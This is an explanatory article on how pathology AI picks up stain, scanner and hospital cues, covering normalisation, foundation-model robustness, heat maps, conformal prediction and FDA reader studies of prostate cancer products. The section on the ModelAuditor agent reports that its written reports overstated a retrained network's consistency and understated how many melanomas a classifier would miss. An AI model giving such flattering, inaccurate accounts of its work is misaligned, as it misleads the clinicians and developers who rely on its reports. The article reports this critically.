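Suppose blank glass has a value of 255 in each channel, and the dye colours are (0.65, 0.70, 0.29) for haematoxylin and (0.07, 0.99, 0.11) for eosin. A purple pixel with red, green and blue values of 117, 72 and 174 has optical densities of about 0.34, 0.55 and 0.17, which gives a haematoxylin amount, h, of 0.5 and an eosin amount, e, of 0.2. If the darkest nuclei have an h of 1.0 on this slide and 0.8 on the reference slide, the software multiplies h by 0.8. With e and the dye colours unchanged, the new pixel is 136, 85 and 186, a paler purple.

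The same step can erase evidence of cancer. Suppose a laboratory stains two patches identically, but the darkest nuclei reach 1.0 in the malignant patch and 0.8 in the benign one because malignant nuclei contain more DNA. If the software normalises each patch separately, the darkest nuclei in both end up at 0.8. Calculating one correction from many of the laboratory's slides would keep the difference, if the laboratory and the reference have a similar mix of diagnoses.

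Normalisation also leaves much of the site signature in place, since Howard and colleagues' networks could still identify hospitals from normalised images. Newer methods use generative networks to produce a recoloured image, but Srisermphoak and colleagues warn that these can introduce artefacts or fail on colours absent from their training data.

### Changing colours during training

Augmentation varies the training images and leaves the test images unchanged. Stain augmentation can separate the dyes in the same way, then multiply h and e by random factors before rebuilding each image. Colour augmentation changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue directly. Both methods make the exact shade a less useful cue.

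In the SCORPION experiment, random colour and stain changes raised agreement between the worst pair of scanners by 3 to 6 points. But accuracy on the ordinary test images rose by about half a point at most, which is within the variation between training runs.

Ryu and colleagues gained more by penalising inconsistency directly:

total loss = labelling loss + λ × (disagreement between the original and recoloured image)

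A larger λ puts more weight on consistency. Agreement between scanners kept rising with λ, but accuracy improved only until λ reached about 0.3 and then fell. At high values of λ, the network can reduce the penalty by giving nearly the same output for every input.

In 2019 Tellez and colleagues compared augmentation with normalisation for CNNs and concluded that the two are generally complementary. Srisermphoak and colleagues re-examined those results only for networks trained with rotated and flipped images. A neural-network normaliser ranked first and greyscale second.

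Augmentation has drawbacks too. A network that sees the same nucleus in many random shades, always with the same label, learns to ignore the darker stain that extra DNA can produce. Random colours also don't imitate differences in sharpness or compression between scanners.

### Greyscale conversion

The paired scans give only modest support for removing colour completely. Srisermphoak and colleagues trained VGG19 with six kinds of greyscale conversion. On the second scanner, the average F1 was between 0.31 and 0.40, compared with 0.30 in colour. On the familiar scanner, it was between 0.33 and 0.42, compared with 0.53 in colour. The greyscale networks' performance varied less between scanners partly because it was already lower on the familiar one.

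Greyscale networks did much better in a test across hospitals. The researchers trained networks to recognise cancerous patches in PANDA slides from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden and tested them on slides from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. The colour VGG19's F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.11, and it found only 6% of the cancerous patches. Its greyscale versions had F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.76. Across three architectures, all 18 greyscale networks beat the colour network of the same design.

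The patients and tissue differed as well as the colours, and the test had only 534 patches. Several greyscale networks scored higher at Radboud than at Karolinska, so the Radboud patches may have been easier or included more cancer, which raises F1. Difficult cases are therefore a less likely explanation for the colour networks' failure.

On CAMELYON16, a colour network outlined tumour better than greyscale networks in intensely purple regions, where converting to greyscale reduced the contrast between neighbouring structures. The greyscale networks did better on paler, pinker tissue.

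### Training against a site classifier

Developers can also penalise a network for carrying information about the hospital. They attach a second classifier to the network's features and train it to identify the hospital, while training the features to detect cancer and to make the hospital classifier fail:

feature loss = cancer loss − λ × hospital loss

The penalty can remove more than colour, because the hospital classifier can use any feature that differs between hospitals. Cancer itself is such a feature when hospitals differ in their mix of patients. In the earlier example, hospital A supplied 900 cancer images and 100 benign ones, and hospital B the reverse. If a network detected cancer perfectly from the shape of nuclei, the hospital classifier could use that result to identify the hospital correctly 90% of the time. The penalty would therefore push the network to discard some of its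 correct evidence of cancer.

Comparing hospitals only within each diagnosis avoids this conflict, because the hospital classifier then has to distinguish hospital A's cancers from hospital B's. This requires enough cases of both diagnoses from each hospital, which the most confounded datasets lack. Methods that used hospital labels did no better than ordinary training on Camelyon17-WILDS, so extra training rules don't guarantee an improvement.

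### Scanner calibration

Physical calibration corrects the scanner's output before a network receives it. A technician scans a test slide of small coloured squares whose true colours have been measured with a laboratory instrument. Software compares the scanner's values with the measured ones and calculates a correction for all later scans.

The correction depends only on the scanner, so it preserves real differences in stain between slides from the same machine. This makes it less likely than normalisation to erase signs of disease, but it also leaves in place all the differences between laboratories' dyes and between one day's staining and the next.

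Calibrating colour can't restore detail that a scanner failed to capture. *Mind the Gap* (2022) describes a U-Net, a CNN for outlining structures, that researchers trained on images from several scanners. This did not fully remove the differences in performance between scanners. Every version of the network did worst on the same scanner, even though the training set always included that scanner's images. Some scanners may produce images that are less useful for finding tumour.

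Researchers could measure the benefit of calibration by running a network on paired scans of each slide, before and after calibration, and comparing how many slides get different results from their two scans.

### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Pathology foundation models may not cope better than most CNNs with differences in preparation, even though they learn from far more slides. Their self-supervised training captures any differences between images, including technical ones, as Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*.

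De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured this in ten models. They used 2,000 TCGA patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Each model turns a patch into a list of numbers, and similar lists count as neighbours. For the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch, the researchers calculated:

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

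If 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1. UNI scored 0.88 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier working on Phikon-v2's output identified the centre of 99.3% of patches but the cancer type of only 83.0%.

The hospital a patch came from also influenced the errors. De Jong and colleagues examined patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong and the neighbours that caused the mistakes. If the hospital made no difference, 20% of these neighbours would have come from the same hospital as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. However, the task was to distinguish five cancers from five different organs, not cancer from benign tissue.

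Kömen and colleagues extended the work to 20 models with PathoROB, a benchmark of 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Their version of the index leaves out neighbours that share both the class and the centre, because these don't show which of the two mattered:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class but another centre, and OS is the number with another class but the same centre. An index of 1 is ideal, and 0.5 means that class and centre have equal influence. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, the models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Scores from the two indices are not comparable, because the older index can exceed 1.

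A model can encode which hospital a patch came from without using that information in a diagnosis, but Kömen and colleagues found that models with a low index also performed worse at new centres. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, describes a model that confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. Combining stain normalisation with a statistical correction of the model's output reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

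Scale improves robustness to some extent. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data in Kömen and colleagues' results. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026), Yajnik, Asif and Minhas applied eleven realistic image changes to twelve foundation models and found diminishing returns from scale, with mid-sized models at least as resilient as larger ones. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports the best robustness yet, but Aignostics, which developed the model, also helped build PathoROB, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be useful.

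### Fine-tuning foundation models on paired scans

Paired scans can be used to train models as well as test them. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) added a loss that encourages a model to produce similar outputs for the same tissue on different scanners. They tested it on one task, predicting a gene mutation in lung cancer.

A later and broader attempt, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), introduces a method called SPECTRA and applies it to seven foundation models. The training images come from a public collection of 46 types of human tissue, stained with 13 versions of H&E and imaged on seven scanners. For each small image, the model has to find the same location among 900 candidate images made with a different scanner or stain. All 900 share one scanner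 and one stain, so recognising the scanner or stain doesn't help.

The training adjusts a set of added weights less than 5% the size of the model. The robustness index rose in all seven models, from a range of 0.470–0.861 to 0.836–0.909. On scanners not used in fine-tuning, the models found the matching location among 256 candidates at least 99% of the time, up from 75–98%. On unfamiliar stains, they found it 88–93% of the time, up from 56–83%. Matching across stains is harder partly because those images come from neighbouring tissue slices. The researchers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so the gains in the index are somewhat inflated.

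SPECTRA also improved average AUC on 38 slide-level tasks, by 0.009 to 0.038 depending on the model, but some results got worse:

- Predicted probabilities became less reliable in four of the seven models.
- On one set of TCGA patches, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points.

Fine-tuning may have caused the TCGA decline by removing either an unwanted shortcut or useful biological information. The shortcut exists because each site code in TCGA belongs to a single combination of hospital and cancer type, so a model that recognises the site can easily guess the cancer. Keeping each hospital's patients in one fold would help to distinguish the two explanations.

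Reliable probabilities matter because products use fixed thresholds. The SPECTRA paper cites a 2026 study by Thiringer and colleagues in which changing the scanner shifted foundation models' probabilities while AUC stayed largely stable. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.1, the order of the slides and the AUC stay the same, but a cancer slide that scored 0.55 now scores 0.45 and falls below a threshold of 0.5.

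### Foundation models and task-specific networks for prostate cancer

Yajnik and colleagues also found that the twelve foundation models consistently outperformed ResNets, both under image changes and on dissimilar data. The largest comparison on prostate biopsies had a different result. In *Foundation Models*, Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025) used more than 100,000 biopsies from 7,342 patients at 15 sites in 11 countries to compare two foundation models with a network they had trained end to end to diagnose and grade prostate cancer.

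The foundation models helped when labelled biopsies were scarce. With enough labels, the task-specific network matched them and sometimes did better. It made fewer clinically significant grading errors and varied less between scanners. The foundation models also used up to 35 times as much energy.

In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, a later study from the same group, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tested the three models on 339 slides from 185 patients in Iraqi Kurdistan. They scanned each slide on three machines, including a low-cost compact scanner. For every model and every pair of scanners, the quadratic weighted kappa between the two sets of grades was above 0.90. Agreement between pathologists was lower, at 0.799.

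The models differed more in accuracy than in stability. The task-specific network correctly identified 94.5% of benign slides (its specificity), while the foundation models Virchow2 and UNI identified 88.4% and 85.4%. It missed slightly more cancers than Virchow2, with a sensitivity of 97.1% compared with 98.9%. The task-specific network made serious errors, such as calling a higher-grade cancer benign, on 5 of 337 slides, compared with 7 for Virchow2 and 16 for UNI.

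These slides were freshly cut because the stain on some of the older originals had faded. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of slide age using the original slides of 10,366 Swedish biopsy cores collected between 1998 and 2015. The task-specific network's kappa was 0.83 for the oldest group and 0.87 for the newest. UNI and Virchow2 performed progressively worse on older slides. The researchers balanced the grades across periods, but each period had different patients, so this is weaker evidence than a paired scan.

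These results do not show that convolution is better than a transformer, because the prostate researchers froze the foundation models' main weights and trained only the final layers, whereas they trained the whole task-specific network on tens of thousands of Scandinavian biopsies. Fine-tuning the foundation models on the same biopsies might close the gap. Still, for a common cancer with plentiful labels, a hospital has no reason to assume that a foundation model will be more accurate or more consistent than a network built for the task.

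## Inspection of trained models: heat maps, audits and uncertainty estimates

Paired scans can show that a network's prediction depends on the scanner, but not which image features produced it. To find those features, researchers trace the prediction back to the pixels behind it and display the result as a heat map. Other researchers try to make networks withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Both approaches detect some faults well but have difficulty with stain colour.

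### How a heat map is computed

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, usually works on the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. It calculates how much the cancer score would rise if the values in a map rose slightly, and averages this over the map to get a single weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero. With two tiny maps:

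```
map 1 (weight 0.5)   map 2 (weight -0.25)   heat map
4  0                 0  2                   2  0
2  0                 0  4                   1  0
```

The top-left value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2, so that corner of the patch contributes most to the cancer score. In a network that reduces a 224-pixel patch to a 7 × 7 grid, each value stands for a square of 32 × 32 pixels, so Grad-CAM can't pinpoint anything much smaller.

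Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reaches single pixels. It starts with the network's output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing it among the neurons that produced it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the basic rule:

share of relevance = neuron's contribution / sum of all contributions × relevance being divided

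Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2.0, and three neurons in the layer before it contributed 3, 2 and −1 to its value. The contributions add up to 4, so the three neurons receive relevances of 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5, which add up to 2.0. Repeating this layer by layer back to the image gives every pixel a positive or negative share of the final score.

### Faults that heat maps have revealed

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to CNNs that recognise tumour in melanoma, breast and lung slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). They compared the resulting heat maps with a pathologist's labels for almost 8,500 individual cells. Cancer cells mostly received more relevance than everything else, with the highest values on nuclei and the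 surrounding cytoplasm.

The melanoma network did worst on this test because it also gave some positive relevance to immune cells inside the tumour. Its AUC for picking out cancer cells rose to 94% without the two test regions (of five) that contained these immune cells. A network that treats immune cells as a sign of cancer could raise false alarms on inflamed benign tissue, and its accuracy on whole patches would not show why.

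The researchers then created three faults on purpose:

- They placed a coloured square of 5 × 5 pixels in the corner of every cancer patch. The square covered 25 of 40,000 pixels and was sometimes hard to see. A network trained on these patches scored 100% on test images that had the same square, and the heat map of a single patch showed that it was relying on the square.
- They used 2,116 breast patches whose labels described only the cell in the middle. The network's relevance gathered at the centre, and it sometimes missed cancer elsewhere in a patch. Training on random crops spread the relevance more evenly and raised the AUC by 5%.
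- They left dead tissue out of the melanoma training set. The resulting network mistook large areas of dead tissue for cancer.

In all three cases, the misleading feature was in a different part of the image from the cancer cells. Hägele and colleagues also knew what they had planted, whereas someone inspecting an unfamiliar network would have to notice an odd pattern and work out what it meant.

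### Why a heat map can miss a dependence on colour

A heat map shows which parts of an image a network relies on, but not whether it uses stain colour or cell shape, because both are in the same place. For example, if a network adds up the blue-purple in each patch and classifies the darkest patches as cancer, its heat map will highlight nuclei, especially in tumour, which tends to have more and darker nuclei. A network that measures the shape of nuclei could produce almost the same map. A pathologist would probably approve of both maps, although the first network would fail at a laboratory with a different stain.

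Delzer and Bender make the same point about colour casts and background textures, which overlap with other features across the whole image. A heat map that matches a pathologist's outline is good evidence against a shortcut such as a pen mark or corner artefact, but weak evidence against one based on stain.

Counterfactual explanations are better suited to checking whether a network depends on colour. A generative model changes an image as little as it can to alter the network's prediction, and a person compares the two versions. If the prediction for a benign patch changes to cancer when the patch turns purple but its cells stay the same, the network depends on colour. The method can fail because tiny changes that look like random noise can also alter the prediction, and a viewer learns nothing from them.

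### Evidence that tumour detectors do use the tumour

In a 2022 preprint, published in *Histopathology* in 2024, Shahamatdar and colleagues asked which tasks networks solve in a trustworthy way. They trained several networks on slides of lung adenocarcinoma for tasks that included finding the tumour and telling tumours with a *KRAS* mutation from those with an *EGFR* mutation.

The networks predicted the mutation better than chance by using the link between mutations and the tumour's growth pattern, but their predictions failed on small pieces of tumour cut out with a laser. They did learn reliable strategies for detecting tumours, and could locate the tumour within the tissue.

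This is a serious objection to any general claim that these networks ignore disease. It agrees with Hägele and colleagues' cell-level results, and the failure on mutations agrees with Dawood and colleagues' audit of molecular markers.

The crop experiments by Okonoda and colleagues don't contradict the finding on tumour detection, because the researchers did not test what networks rely on when trained on whole patches. But a finding about lung slides can't guarantee that a detector is sound if its training set links diagnosis to hospital much more strongly than the lung slides did.

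### Correcting a network that has learned colour

Delzer and Bender built a training set with such a link. They took Camelyon17 images from two hospitals, one with pink-looking slides and one with more purple slides, and chose 1,000 so that 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous images came from the other. They trained a ResNet-18 on 800 of the images, used the other 200 for validation, and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy.

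That checkpoint scored 99.0% in validation. It scored 55.3% on 6,800 test images, with equal numbers of healthy and cancerous tissue images from each hospital. A program that sorted only by hospital would have scored 98% in validation and 50% on the test images. In the worst of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, the network classified 9.2% of the images correctly.

The network scored 99% on the validation set, but its two errors were a warning. The set had only two images of each rare combination, and both errors were on the same combination, so the network scored 0% on that group.

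In a second version, half of the healthy images came from each hospital, but 98% of the cancerous ones still came from one. The network performed less poorly, scoring 88.5% in validation and 75.4% on the test.

Delzer and Bender then tried five ways of repairing the trained networks:

- Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each combination. Here that meant 32 images.
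- Group DRO continues training with extra weight on the combinations that have the highest loss.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to colour, and removes it. If a patch has features (3, 4), the second number measures colour and its usual value is 1, the patch becomes (3, 1).
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction but leaves the features in place. It retrains the network with a penalty for responding to colour.
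- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that flip the network's answer and asks an expert whether the diagnosis has really changed. If it hasn't, the image joins the training set with its original label.

| Method | Labels needed besides the diagnosis | Test accuracy, first version | Test accuracy, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 55.3% | 75.4% |
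| Deep feature reweighting | Colour, for a balanced subset | 63.2% | 81.8% |
| Group DRO | Colour, for every image | 72.6% | 81.0% |
| P-ClArC | Colour, for a representative subset | 72.1% | 81.5% |
| RR-ClArC | Colour, for a representative subset | 81.3% | 75.1% |
| CFKD | An expert's verdict on each altered image | 78.7% | 75.4% |

The two methods that helped most in the first version did nothing useful in the second. Most of the study's nine datasets were not medical, and CFKD had the best average accuracy on six of the nine. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. The study used only one starting network per dataset, so small differences between methods mean little. The choice of settings was also unreliable, because accuracy in a rare group with two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

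CFKD needs no colour labels, but it needs many verdicts. With four altered versions of each of the 1,000 images, there were 4,000 to give. Delzer and Bender used a second network instead of a pathologist to give them. They had trained that network on balanced data, which a developer with this problem would not have.

The labels that the other methods need are easy to get if the suspected cue is the hospital, since most archives record it, but much harder to get if nobody knows what the cue is. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) is meant for unknown cues. It clusters the heat maps of many images so that images the network classifies by the same cue end up together, and a person then decides what each cluster has in common.

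SpRAy worked poorly on stain colour. In the first version, it grouped some healthy images by a black bar that crossed them, and never produced usable colour labels for the healthy class. In the second, it labelled only about two-thirds of the healthy images correctly, and the best correction method then gained about 2 points instead of 6. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand. They already knew which cue they were looking for, and doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results.

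### An automated auditor

Another approach is to change the images in many plausible ways and measure which changes reduce the network's performance most. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, automated this with ModelAuditor, an agent built on a large language model. The developer specifies where the network will be used. Two sub-agents then debate which performance measures and image changes are relevant, and the software runs hundreds of tests. Finally, the agent writes a report and gives advice on retraining. An audit takes under ten minutes and costs less than $0.50.

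The researchers tested the agent on four networks trained on Camelyon17 with one hospital left out. At that hospital, AUC was 7% lower on average, and the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 22% higher. Retraining with the colour and tissue-preparation changes that the agent recommended recovered up to 15% of the lost accuracy, more than a standard set of random image changes did. For AUC, the gain would be about one point.

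The agent's written reports need checking. After one network was retrained, a fresh copy of the agent concluded that the network could "perform consistently with different scanning equipment and preparation methods", which seems inconsistent with the small recovery. In a separate audit of a skin cancer classifier, sensitivity fell from 0.59 to 0.47 when the brightness changed. The agent's summary warned that the classifier would miss one in three melanomas, but at a sensitivity of 0.47 it would miss more than half.

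### Allowing a network to abstain

Even if a network's faults can't all be removed in advance, it could pass doubtful slides to a pathologist. One way to measure doubt is to run the same image through the network many times, with different parts randomly switched off each time, and see how much the predictions vary. *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* (2022) used uncertainty thresholds to separate confident from doubtful predictions of lung cancer type. The confident predictions were more accurate, including on slides from other institutions.

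A threshold of this kind comes with no promise about the error rate. Conformal prediction does make one, and Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, brought it to biopsies. It has three steps:

1. Run the trained network on n new slides with known diagnoses. For each, record 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis.
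2. Choose an acceptable miss rate, α. Sort the recorded values from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off.
3. For each later slide, list every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than the cut-off.

With 19 slides and a miss rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th value is 0.70, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. A slide with probabilities of 0.82 for cancer and 0.18 for benign is listed only as cancer. A slide with 0.60 and 0.40 gets both diagnoses, which amounts to abstaining.

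On average, the list will contain the correct diagnosis for at least 90% of later slides. But a list with both diagnoses always counts as correct. If the network lists both diagnoses for half the slides and is wrong on 10% of all slides, every error is in the other half, where its error rate is 20%.

*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUECAM, a system that combines conformal prediction with two other tools. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work in June 2026. One tool is a modified final stage that keeps dissimilar images far apart inside the network, so unfamiliar slides stand out. The other is a filter that discards patches that don't help with the diagnosis, which removed two-thirds of the training patches. The task was to tell two types of lung cancer apart, not to detect cancer.

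In the preprint, an ordinary Inception V3 misclassified 14 patients in the TCGA test group, which probably had about 90. With TRUECAM and a permitted miss rate of 5%, it misclassified fewer than four and abstained on about 15. With a stricter limit of 1%, a version without the patch filter was wrong in only 1.9% of its definite answers, but the reported gains imply that it gave a correct definite answer for only about a third of the patients.

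TRUECAM also has to reject slides from cancers it wasn't trained to classify. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's VUMC News compares the problem to showing a jaguar to a network trained only on African mammals, which may confidently label it a leopard. Zhang and colleagues mixed the lung slides with an equal number from patients with other cancers. Without a filter for unfamiliar slides, the list contained the correct diagnosis for 47.8% of patients instead of 95%. A drop of about half is expected, because neither lung cancer type can be the correct diagnosis for another cancer, such as a bladder tumour.

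Zhang and colleagues' best filter had to reject 39% of the genuine lung slides to catch 99% of the foreign ones. A further adjustment brought coverage back to about 95% by increasing abstentions. They acknowledge that a filter tuned on known foreign slides may miss other kinds after deployment.

### Confident errors from a shortcut

The guarantee of conformal prediction depends on exchangeability, which means that the slides used to set the cut-off and the later slides could be shuffled together without changing their joint distribution. Slides from a new hospital can violate this condition without the network's confidence scores showing it.

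The earlier network that uses only colour is right 95% of the time at the training hospitals and 50% of the time at a new one. If it always gives a probability of 0.95 to the diagnosis that the colour suggests, then 95% of the recorded values on slides from the training hospitals are 0.05 and the rest are 0.95. For a miss rate of 10%, the cut-off is 0.05, so every slide gets a single answer.

At the new hospital, the network still gives a probability of 0.95 for every slide and never abstains, but half its answers are wrong. Its confidence depends on how clearly a slide's colour points to one diagnosis, and the slides are just as dark or as pale as before.

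A filter for unfamiliar slides may not help either. If both shades were common in training, no single slide looks unusual, because only the link between shade and diagnosis has changed. A network that does not use the shape of the nuclei cannot detect the mismatch. The filter is more likely to work if the new laboratory's colours lie outside the range of the training slides.

Resetting the cut-off with slides from the new hospital would restore the guaranteed miss rate. Half the recorded values would be 0.95, so the cut-off would rise to 0.95 and the network would list both diagnoses for every slide, which would no longer be misleading but would be useless to the hospital. The hospital would need its own slides with confirmed diagnoses to set that cut-off, and it could use the same slides to measure the network's accuracy directly.

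## Reader studies and the rules for putting a product on the market

When a company wants to sell a cancer detector in the United States, the FDA looks at whether the software is accurate, whether it gives the same answer when a slide is scanned again, and whether pathologists do better with it. Reader studies test the last of these by having the same pathologists judge the same slides with and without the software. The company doesn't have to find out which image features its network uses.

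The FDA has authorised two products that detect cancer on tissue slides, Paige Prostate in 2021 and Ibex Prostate Detect in 2025. Both companies' public files include results relevant to shortcuts, but neither describes a test designed to find them.

### How a reader study works

Each pathologist's unaided result is the baseline for their aided result, so differences in skill between pathologists largely cancel out. The timing of the two readings matters more. In a sequential design, the pathologist gives an answer, sees the software's output and can change the answer at once. A pathologist who knows help is coming may read less carefully the first time, and a second look can correct a mistake even without software.

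The alternative is to separate the two readings by a washout period of some weeks, so that the pathologist forgets the slides. But pathologists don't always agree with their own earlier readings, so some answers will change for reasons unrelated to the software.

In both designs, the result depends on which slides the company chose. If the software relies on a shortcut that happens to work on those slides, its answers will be correct, and pathologists who follow them will also become more accurate.

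### Paige Prostate: development and stand-alone tests

The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics has republished, describes Paige Prostate as a "deterministic deep learning system" without naming the type of network. The company developed it with these slides:

| Set | Slide images | Where the slides came from | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 33,543 | One US hospital | Leica AT2 |
| Tuning | 5,598 | The same hospital | Leica AT2 |
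| Test | 5,598 | The tuning slides, scanned again | Philips |
| Test | 10,605 | Other hospitals | Leica AT2 |

The summary is inconsistent about the tuning and test sets. It says they have no patients in common, but 5,598 of the test images show slides from the tuning set. A breakdown by race also adds up to 8,981 tuning slides. Neither problem affects the later studies, which used slides from other patients.

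One hospital prepared all the training slides, so the network could not have learned to associate particular hospitals with cancer. It could still have associated cancer with other differences between the slides, such as ink on some of them or day-to-day changes in staining.

The company then ran the finished software on the 728 slides whose results appear in the first section. Sensitivity was 94.5% and specificity was 94.0%. The company scanned every slide on one Philips machine, so this also tested the software on a scanner model absent from its training. Nearly half the cancers measured 0.5 mm or less, which made the test harder than routine work. A cancer slide counted as correct only if the software also marked the right spot. The software called 9 of the 311 cancer slides benign and marked the wrong spot on another 8.

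| Source of the slides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 94.1% | 96.7% |
| 217 outside sites | 94.9% | 91.9% |

The software raised false alarms on 3.3% of benign slides from the training hospital and 8.1% of those from outside hospitals. There were only 25 false alarms in total, so chance could nearly explain the difference. The outside slides may also have been harder cases, because those hospitals had sent them for an expert opinion.

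According to the summary, the false alarms were caused by blur, pen marks and other artefacts rather than benign glands that resemble cancer, so the network reacted to non-biological features on at least some slides. Pathologists sometimes mark tumours in ink, so the network could have learned to associate ink with cancer during training, but the summary gives no information about ink on the training slides.

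The training hospital supplied 43.7% of the cancer slides in the test set and 43.9% of the benign ones, so software that only distinguished that hospital's slides from outside slides would have done no better than chance. This is reassuring, but the outside sites supplied fewer than two slides each on average, too few to reveal a failure at any one of them.

In the precision study, operators repeatedly scanned 35 cancer slides and 36 benign slides. With three scans on one machine, the results were correct 99.0% of the time for cancer and 94.4% for benign tissue. With three operators and three machines, the figures were 100% and 93.5%.

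Results for benign slides varied more than the averages show. Of the 36 benign slides, 30 were classified correctly on all three machines. The other six, or one in six, had seven errors in total, and each was called benign on at least one machine and suspicious on another. Rescanning on a single machine also changed the result for at least three slides, so ordinary variation between scans explains part of the difference. The machines were in different parts of one institution and were presumably all Philips scanners, the only model on the label, so the study can't show how results would change on another model.

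### Paige Prostate: the reader study

Sixteen pathologists, two of them specialists in urological pathology, read 527 slides, each from a different patient, of which 171 contained cancer. For each slide, a pathologist chose "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer for more information", then immediately saw the software's result and answered again. The analysis counted deferrals as positive answers.

| Average of 16 pathologists | Without software | With software | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
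|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.5% | 96.8% | 7.3 points (3.9 to 11.4) |
| Specificity | 88.4% | 89.5% | 1.1 points (−0.7 to 3.4) |

The individual results reproduce these averages. Much of the gain came from pathologists deferring slides they would otherwise have called "no cancer". Of the 13.3 cancer slides per pathologist that moved out of "no cancer", 10.6 moved to "defer". If only a definite answer of "cancer" counts, sensitivity rose from 75.6% to 80.2%.

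One generalist's sensitivity rose by 24.0 points and specificity by 13.8. Without that person, the average gains would be 6.2 points in sensitivity and 0.2 in specificity. On average, the two specialists gained 2.9 points in sensitivity and lost 1.3 in specificity, so the product probably helps most where specialists are scarce.

The company excluded slides with blur, folded tissue or scanning artefacts from the reader study. Similar conditions caused false alarms in the stand-alone test, so the finding of unchanged specificity may be too favourable. The pathologists also did not reread the slides without the software for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from looking twice.

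The FDA acknowledges that the study didn't evaluate the effect on patients' final diagnoses. Pathologists usually examine 12 to 14 biopsies from a patient and can order special stains when in doubt, which the study did not allow. Suppose a pathologist misses 10.5% of cancerous biopsies, the unaided average in the study. If a patient has cancer in two biopsies and the misses are independent, the chance of missing both is about 1.1%. The FDA therefore concludes in its decision summary that the benefit per patient would probably be "substantially lower than 7.3%".

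Paige's announcement of the published study gives 610 slides, but the FDA's analysis used 527 because it left out 83 from patients who already had a slide in the set. An earlier study of a previous version used a four-week washout, and NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence* reports that average sensitivity in that study rose from 74% to 90%. The two studies used different versions and slides, so the larger gain can't be credited to the washout.

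### Ibex Prostate Detect

The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record lists the product as Galen Second Read and dates its clearance to 24 January 2025. CAP TODAY (2025) carried the company's announcement, which gives the February date and uses the name Ibex Prostate Detect. To receive 510(k) clearance, a product must be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case Paige Prostate.

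Ibex's second-look software works only with the same Philips scanner model as Paige Prostate. Ibex's summary, published by the FDA, does not include the number of slides used to train the software's convolutional network.

The precision study used 39 cancer slides and 38 benign ones. On one scanner, results were correct 97.4% of the time for cancer and 88.6% for benign tissue. Across three scanners of the same model, the figures were 96.6% and 86.0%. The slides differ from Paige's, so these figures don't show which product gives more consistent results.

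Ibex then ran the software alone on 347 patients whose biopsies pathologists had originally called benign. A panel of experts reviewed the slides to find any missed cancers:

| Unit of analysis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Slide | 81.0% | 91.6% |
| Patient | 80.8% | 46.9% |

Specificity is much lower per patient than per slide because one false alarm on any slide flags the whole patient. With 12 benign slides and independent errors, the chance of no false alarm would be 0.916^12, or 35%. The observed 46.9% is higher, probably because false alarms cluster in certain patients, but it still means the software flagged more than half the patients who had no cancer.

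The company's announcement gives a 13% rate of missed cancers among consecutive patients and a positive predictive value of 99.6% for the heat map. The FDA summary includes neither figure, and both are hard to assess without the underlying counts.

In the reader study, 12 pathologists at four sites read 772 slides, with three pathologists per slide. Sensitivity rose from 90.5% to 93.9% and specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%. Both changes were statistically significant.

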